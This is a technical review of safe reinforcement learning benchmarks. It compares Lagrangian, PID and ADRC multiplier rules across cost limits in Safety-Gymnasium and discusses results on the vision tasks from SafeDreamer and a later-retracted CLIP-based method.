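In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues at Leiden University used OmniSafe's code for an independent test of different cost limits. They trained PPO on four level-1 navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks, all from Safety-Gymnasium.

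They first kept the multiplier fixed throughout training. For each task they tried 25 values between 0.1 and 10 and plotted the resulting rewards against the costs. The curve approximates the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no other policy has both more reward and less cost. Where the curve is steep, a slightly stricter cost limit greatly reduces the reward. They also used the sweep to estimate the fixed multiplier that would just meet a chosen limit.

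They then compared this fixed multiplier with CPPO-PID and with the plain update rule of PPO-Lag, which they call gradient ascent. Each method had to meet two limits per task, 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for velocity. They ran every setting with ten seeds for 35 million steps per run, and averaged the scores over the last 5% of training. The whole study took 2,480 runs.

The best fixed multiplier varied widely with the task and the limit. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 on PointPush1 and 4.33 on PointButton1. On PointGoal1, it rose from 2.31 to 4.67 when the limit fell from 25 to 10.

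No method won consistently. The table below shows which one earned the most reward within each limit, with its reward and cost.

| Task | Lower limit (10 or 25) | Higher limit (25 or 400) |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | Fixed: 43.42 / 3.91 | PID: 46.10 / 23.37 |
| PointGoal1 | Plain: 6.62 / 9.06 | None met the limit |
| PointButton1 | Plain: 0.47 / 7.78 | PID: 5.41 / 24.85 |
| PointPush1 | Plain: 0.59 / 8.88 | PID: 5.49 / 20.36 |
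| Hopper | Plain: 1,683 / 24.54 | PID: 1,713 / 347.49 |
| Walker2d | Plain: 3,128 / 22.64 | Plain: 3,400 / 381.70 |
| HalfCheetah | PID: 2,965 / 16.76 | Fixed: 4,089 / 283.79 |
| Ant | PID: 3,332 / 18.60 | Plain: 2,727 / 323.48 |

The plain rule won seven of the 16 comparisons, PID won six, and the fixed multiplier won two. Walker2d is the only task where the same method won at both limits.

PointGoal1 shows how much depends on the cost limit. At a limit of 10, the plain rule had a reward of 6.62 and a cost of 9.06, while PID had a reward of 22.34 and a cost of 27.47. PID's reward was more than three times as high, but the plain rule did better because it stayed within the limit, while PID's cost was nearly three times the limit. At a limit of 25, the plain rule's reward rose to 22.83 and its cost to 25.52, or about one extra point of reward for each extra unit of cost. PID had a reward of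 24.73 and a cost of 30.84, and the fixed multiplier had a reward of 23.80 and a cost of 25.48. All three exceeded the limit, the plain rule and the fixed multiplier by about 2%.

PID's cost on this task barely changed when the limit fell from 25 to 10, perhaps because its multiplier moved too slowly. Spoor and colleagues set the proportional and integral gains to 0.0001 and the derivative gain to zero. With those gains, a cost 17 above the limit adds about 0.0017 to the integral term in each round, or about 3 over the 1,750 rounds of training. The plain rule's learning rate, 0.035, is 350 times the integral gain. The study tested no other PID gains, so its results apply to these gains rather than to PID control in general.

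Some of the wins at a limit of 25 are also narrow. On PointButton1, the plain rule earned slightly more reward than PID (5.59 compared with 5.41) but lost because its cost of 26.73 was over the limit. It would have won if the limit had a 10% tolerance.

On the velocity tasks, a much looser limit often brought little benefit. When the limit on Hopper rose from 25 to 400, the plain rule's average cost rose from about 25 to 358, but its reward stayed at 1,683. On Ant, its reward fell from 3,387 to 2,727. A looser limit can't lower the best achievable reward, so the training must have worked less well. The fixed multiplier was even less reliable. On Ant at a limit of 25, its reward averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so some runs failed badly. On HalfCheetah, where it won, its average cost of 284 was well under the limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 428, so at least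 one run must have gone far over the limit.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at several limits, including one where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter.

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20 and 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15 and 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50 and 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant | 5 and 400 |

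The recommended limits don't include the usual 25 for any task. Even the stricter recommendation for PointButton1 is 50, which fits the very low rewards most algorithms earned on Button. The study compared the update rules at only a few of the recommended limits, namely 10 on PointPush1 and 400 on the velocity tasks.

### Training length and network size

The Leiden study also found a much higher reward for PPO-Lag than the one in OmniSafe's table. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, OmniSafe lists a reward of 12.96 at a cost of 25.80 after 10 million steps. Spoor and colleagues obtained 22.83 at almost the same cost after 35 million. OmniSafe's table lists 18.51 for TRPO-Lag on this task, so changing the settings raised PPO-Lag's reward more than switching to TRPO-Lag would have.

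Longer training is an obvious explanation, but it wasn't the only unusual setting. Spoor and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. On PointGoal1 that gives the policy about 295,000 weights, compared with about 8,000 in SafePO. They also rescaled the gradients, following Stooke and colleagues' work on PID control. The policy moves in the direction

(1 − u)∇J^R − uβ∇J^C, where u = λ/(1 + λ)

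and β is the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal influence on the update, whatever their units. A large λ shifts the balance towards cost without making the whole update larger.

Any of these changes could have helped PPO-Lag, and the study didn't test them separately. It also didn't train TRPO-Lag, which might have improved just as much. The result makes the published gap between the two algorithms on PointGoal1 less convincing, but it doesn't show that PPO-Lag is better.

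Costs also appear to vary much less in the Leiden results, with a standard deviation of 0.56 compared with OmniSafe's 34.99. At least part of this difference arises because each Leiden score is an average over the last 1,750 episodes of a run.

### A newer rule for the multiplier

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make the multiplier less sensitive to its settings in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They use a technique called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their rule makes cost follow a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit, instead of pushing cost straight there. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from noise and from the changing policy, and adjusts the multiplier to compensate. The plain and PID rules are special cases of this one.

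The tests used OmniSafe. Two of the authors, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, also wrote that library, so the tests are not an independent check of it. The table below shows how often cost exceeded the limit during training on the Racecar Goal task.

| Underlying algorithm | Plain rule | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 80.87% | 72.30% | 47.08% |
| TRPO | 64.31% | 49.33% | 34.03% |
| TD3 | 75.26% | 73.31% | 71.24% |

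ADRC helped PPO and TRPO considerably but made little difference to TD3, which learns from data gathered by earlier versions of its policy as well as the current one.

The paper's abstract gives larger improvements, with reductions of up to 74% in violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. These figures match the improvements over PID at the best setting in a sensitivity test on Racecar Goal. In the main results for PPO on the same task, ADRC's violation rate was 35% lower than PID's.

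Zhang and colleagues call their method robust because it beat the PID and plain rules at every setting they tried. But the choice of setting still made a large difference, with PPO's violation rate falling from 69.98% to 20.43% when they lowered one control gain from 1 to 0.01. The same table has only one PID result, so it doesn't show how much similar tuning would have improved PID.

The paper contains another example of scores that vary within one library. On Swimmer, CPPO-PID scored 30.10 in the paper and 91.05 in OmniSafe's table. The standard deviation of OmniSafe's result is 62.68, so differences between runs could explain the gap.

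### Changes to the tasks

Scores can also differ because the tasks have changed. When Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym, they adjusted the Point and Car robots to stop them oscillating too much. A 2019 PointGoal1 score is therefore not directly comparable with a Safety-Gymnasium score, even though the task has the same name.

According to the release notes reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 0.2.0 introduced the current velocity tasks, with the new speed limits. Version 1.1.0 updated the camera-based building and Formula One tasks, and version 1.2.0 changed multi-agent tasks and added a robot called FreightFranka. The notes for 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 list no changes to single-agent navigation or velocity tasks, so scores on those tasks should be comparable across these updates.

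The camera-based tasks need more care because two researchers who train on the same building task may be using different versions of it, depending on where they got the software. Ji and colleagues explain in the project's README that versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 were too large to upload to PyPI, the standard source of Python packages, so users have to download them from GitHub.

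## What is known about the vision tasks

The scores in the previous sections come from agents that receive a short list of numbers. Safety-Gymnasium also has a group of tasks designed for agents that see only camera images. The paper that introduced these tasks contains no scores for them, so it does not support the common claim that every algorithm fails at them.

### The scenes

Ji and colleagues describe five families of vision tasks, three on a construction site and two on a racetrack. At level 0, the agent only has to complete the task. Higher levels add things to avoid or make the route longer.

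| Task | The job | What to avoid at level 1 | Change at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildingGoal | Dock at marked positions | Hazardous areas | Exhaust fans as well |
| BuildingButton | Operate several machines | Other robots and obstacles | More robots and obstacles |
| BuildingPush | Move a box to marked positions | Restricted areas | Fuel drums as well |
| Race | Reach a goal | Grass and roadside objects | A more distant start |
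| FormulaOne | Reach checkpoints along a track | Barriers and track fences | Denser barriers near checkpoints |

The agent can receive colour images with or without depth data, which gives the distance to whatever each pixel shows. The menu of the Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists two more vision tasks, FadingEasy and FadingHard.

According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision*, an agent receives camera input only if the environment's name includes the word "Vision", as in SafetyAntGoal0Vision-v0. Without it, even the Building, Race and FormulaOne tasks return a list of numbers. The ordinary navigation tasks, such as Goal, also have camera versions. A score on FormulaOne or Goal can therefore come from an agent with or without camera input.

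### Why images make the problem harder

In SafetyPointGoal1, the agent usually receives 60 numbers, including lidar readings that identify nearby hazards. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, none labelled as a hazard, so an agent given images has to learn which patterns of pixels matter while it learns to drive.

A camera also has a limited field of view. The lidar covers all directions, so a hazard behind the robot still appears in its readings, but the hazard leaves the view of a single forward camera once the robot has driven past it. Two situations can then look identical even though reversing is safe in one and would take the robot into a hazard in the other. An agent needs some form of memory to tell them apart.

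### The missing scores

Neither the Safety-Gymnasium paper nor OmniSafe's table of on-policy results includes scores for the vision tasks. The documentation's introduction to these tasks explains how to select them but gives no results. These sources therefore don't show that the vision tasks are easy or that every algorithm fails on them.

### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2024, reports an early test of safe reinforcement learning from images. Four of its five authors also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, so this is not an independent test of the benchmark.

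Unlike PPO-Lag and CPO, SafeDreamer first learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. It builds on DreamerV3, an earlier world-model algorithm with no cost limit. One part of the network compresses each image into a code. Another predicts the next code from the current one, a running memory of earlier images, and the chosen action. Other parts reconstruct the image and predict reward and cost. The agent can then try out actions in the model without running the simulator.

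Huang and colleagues tested three versions:

| Version | How it chooses actions | How it limits cost |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Plans at every decision | Rejects plans with too much predicted cost |
| OSRP-Lag | Plans at every decision | Also subtracts cost, weighted by a PID multiplier |
| BSRP-Lag | Uses a policy trained inside the model | Lagrangian penalty during training |

The planner in OSRP samples 500 sequences of 15 actions and runs each one through the world model. It scales the predicted cost of a sequence up to a whole episode:

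estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

Here H is the length of the plan and L the length of the episode. With H = 15 and L = 1,000, one unsafe step in the plan would give an estimate of about 67, far above the experiments' limit of 2. If enough sequences fall under the limit, the planner keeps only those and ranks them by reward. Otherwise it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first. It then samples new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process, for six rounds in total. It carries out only the first action of the final plan.

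A 15-step plan can miss a hazard further ahead, so OSRP-Lag adds a learned estimate of later cost when ranking plans. BSRP-Lag saves time by not planning at every decision. Instead, it uses a policy already trained on imagined 15-step sequences.

The limit of 2 is much stricter than the usual 25. Huang and colleagues chose 2 rather than zero because a learned cost model predicts small positive costs even in safe situations, so with a limit of zero the planner might reject every plan.

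### SafeDreamer's results from images

The main experiments used camera versions of five standard navigation tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1. The agents received front and rear views, so hazards left the image less often. Each algorithm trained for 2 million steps, with five runs per experiment.

The comparison included DreamerV3 and two safe algorithms that learn from images, LAMBDA and Safe SLAC. LAMBDA adds a Lagrangian penalty to an older version of Dreamer. Safe SLAC also uses a Lagrangian penalty and learns a compact representation of the images, but doesn't use its model to plan.

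BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA with 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3 while incurring almost no cost. Safe SLAC's cost stopped falling after a certain point, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in its model. Their paper shows the results for individual tasks as curves without listing final scores, so precise comparisons with the OmniSafe tables aren't possible.

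Huang and colleagues lowered the cost limit for LAMBDA and Safe SLAC from 25 to 2. An algorithm that fails at this limit could still pass the standard test, as one with an average cost of 10 would.

No version of SafeDreamer was best on every task. On PointButton1, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it could plan around the obstacles' latest positions. On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag learned to wedge the front of the robot into a gap in the box and push the box quickly. The two planning versions struggled to find this trick, possibly because their plans were too short and too few.

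One experiment supports the idea that much of the difficulty is visual. When Huang and colleagues trained the world model on PointGoal1 without having it reconstruct images, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. A model that doesn't have to reproduce the scene may discard the details that identify a hazard.

Huang and colleagues also tested BSRP-Lag on one of the racetrack scenes, FormulaOne at level 1, using images of 64 by 64 pixels.

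| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| SafeDreamer (BSRP-Lag) | 25.3 | 0.43 |

SafeDreamer earned 79% of DreamerV3's reward with less than 1% of its cost. SafeDreamer's cost approached zero after about 1.5 million steps. This result contradicts the claim that every algorithm fails on the vision tasks, but it covers only one scene at one level, and the only comparison was with DreamerV3, which had no cost limit. The experiments didn't include Race or any of the Building tasks.

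### A 2026 claim about FormulaOne

FormulaOne at level 2 appeared to be much harder in a paper from June 2026. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, introduced VLMPPOLag, a version of PPO-Lag that uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. During training, CLIP compares each camera image with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A match with a description of safe driving adds to the reward. The average match with descriptions of danger enters the update of the Lagrange multiplier:

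λ ← λ + η₁(J^C − d) + η₂(c̄ − τ)

The first two terms are the ordinary PPO-Lag rule. In the last term, c̄ is the average danger score, τ is a reference level and η₂ sets how strongly the score affects the multiplier. This term was meant to raise the multiplier when the images looked dangerous, before many collisions had happened. The full method also has a confidence gate, which shrinks the reward bonus when an image matches the safe and dangerous descriptions about equally well.

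The table shows the results after 1 million training steps with a cost limit of 25. The full method used five seeds, and most of the others used three.

| Algorithm | Logged reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no cost limit | 1.3 | 269.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.7 | 55.8 |
| PPO-Lag with a novelty signal | 0.4 | 45.7 |
| CPO | 0.3 | 36.1 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| CPO with a CLIP reward | 50.9 | 33.9 |
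| VLMPPOLag with confidence gate | 31.8 | 22.5 |

Tetteh and Fleming concluded that each of the five constrained baselines failed on reward or cost, and that only their own method did well on both. CPPO-PID met the cost limit but got almost no reward, while CPO with a CLIP reward appeared to get a high reward but exceeded the limit.

### The September follow-up

Three months later, the same authors undercut most of these conclusions in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). They explain that the policy acted on a list of 44 numbers and that only CLIP received the camera images. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether an agent can drive safely from camera images.

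The high rewards came from the CLIP bonus. The method rescales CLIP's similarity score so that a similarity of zero counts as 0.5, then multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the reward at every step. Without the confidence gate, images unrelated to the descriptions would add 50 points over a 1,000-step episode. VLMPPOLag without the gate scored about 64 points at all three levels, regardless of the obstacles. When Tetteh and Fleming evaluated the gated method without the bonus, its average reward at level 2 fell from 31.8 to 0.06.

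In 1,000 evaluation episodes from 20 runs, no car completed any of the seven stages of the route. Groups of runs that covered more distance generally had higher costs, so a low cost mostly meant that the car had hardly moved. Unconstrained PPO didn't complete a stage either, and it has no cost limit that could explain the failure, so these agents had not learned the driving task.

The original comparison with PPO-Lag was also uneven, because PPO-Lag used 10 rounds of policy updates per batch while VLMPPOLag used 40, and their initial multipliers differed. With matched settings, PPO-Lag's training cost was 20.9 instead of 55.8, slightly below the 22.5 of the full VLMPPOLag method. The matched result comes from only two seeds, but it removes the evidence that VLMPPOLag was safer.

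The danger score had almost no influence on the multiplier. The term containing it never exceeded 0.005 in size, while the typical gap between cost and the limit was about 15. The June paper showed one episode in which the danger score rose several steps before a collision, but in a larger test of 360 episodes, none of the CLIP scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before contact.

VLMPPOLag with the confidence gate did better in one setting of MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator. With the densest traffic and the largest map, the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. The MetaDrive policies took numbers rather than images as input.

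### Which algorithms struggle, and after how much training

PPO, PPO-Lag, CPO and CPPO-PID all earned very little reward on FormulaOne at level 2 after 1 million steps with numerical inputs. OmniSafe's main table uses ten times as many steps, and longer runs might do better. One PPO-Lag run of 1 million steps took Tetteh and Fleming about 19 hours, so 10 million steps would take about eight days at that speed.

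SafeDreamer's success at level 1 doesn't show that it would also succeed at level 2, where the barriers are denser. The two sets of results also differ in level, input and amount of training, so they don't show that world models beat PPO-Lag on FormulaOne.

The clearest evidence that learning from images is difficult comes from LAMBDA and Safe SLAC on the five navigation tasks. After 2 million steps with a cost limit of 2, both had much higher costs than SafeDreamer. Huang and colleagues ran PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and CPO on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with numerical inputs only. These algorithms could reduce cost but struggled to earn much reward, so a strict limit was already difficult for them without images.
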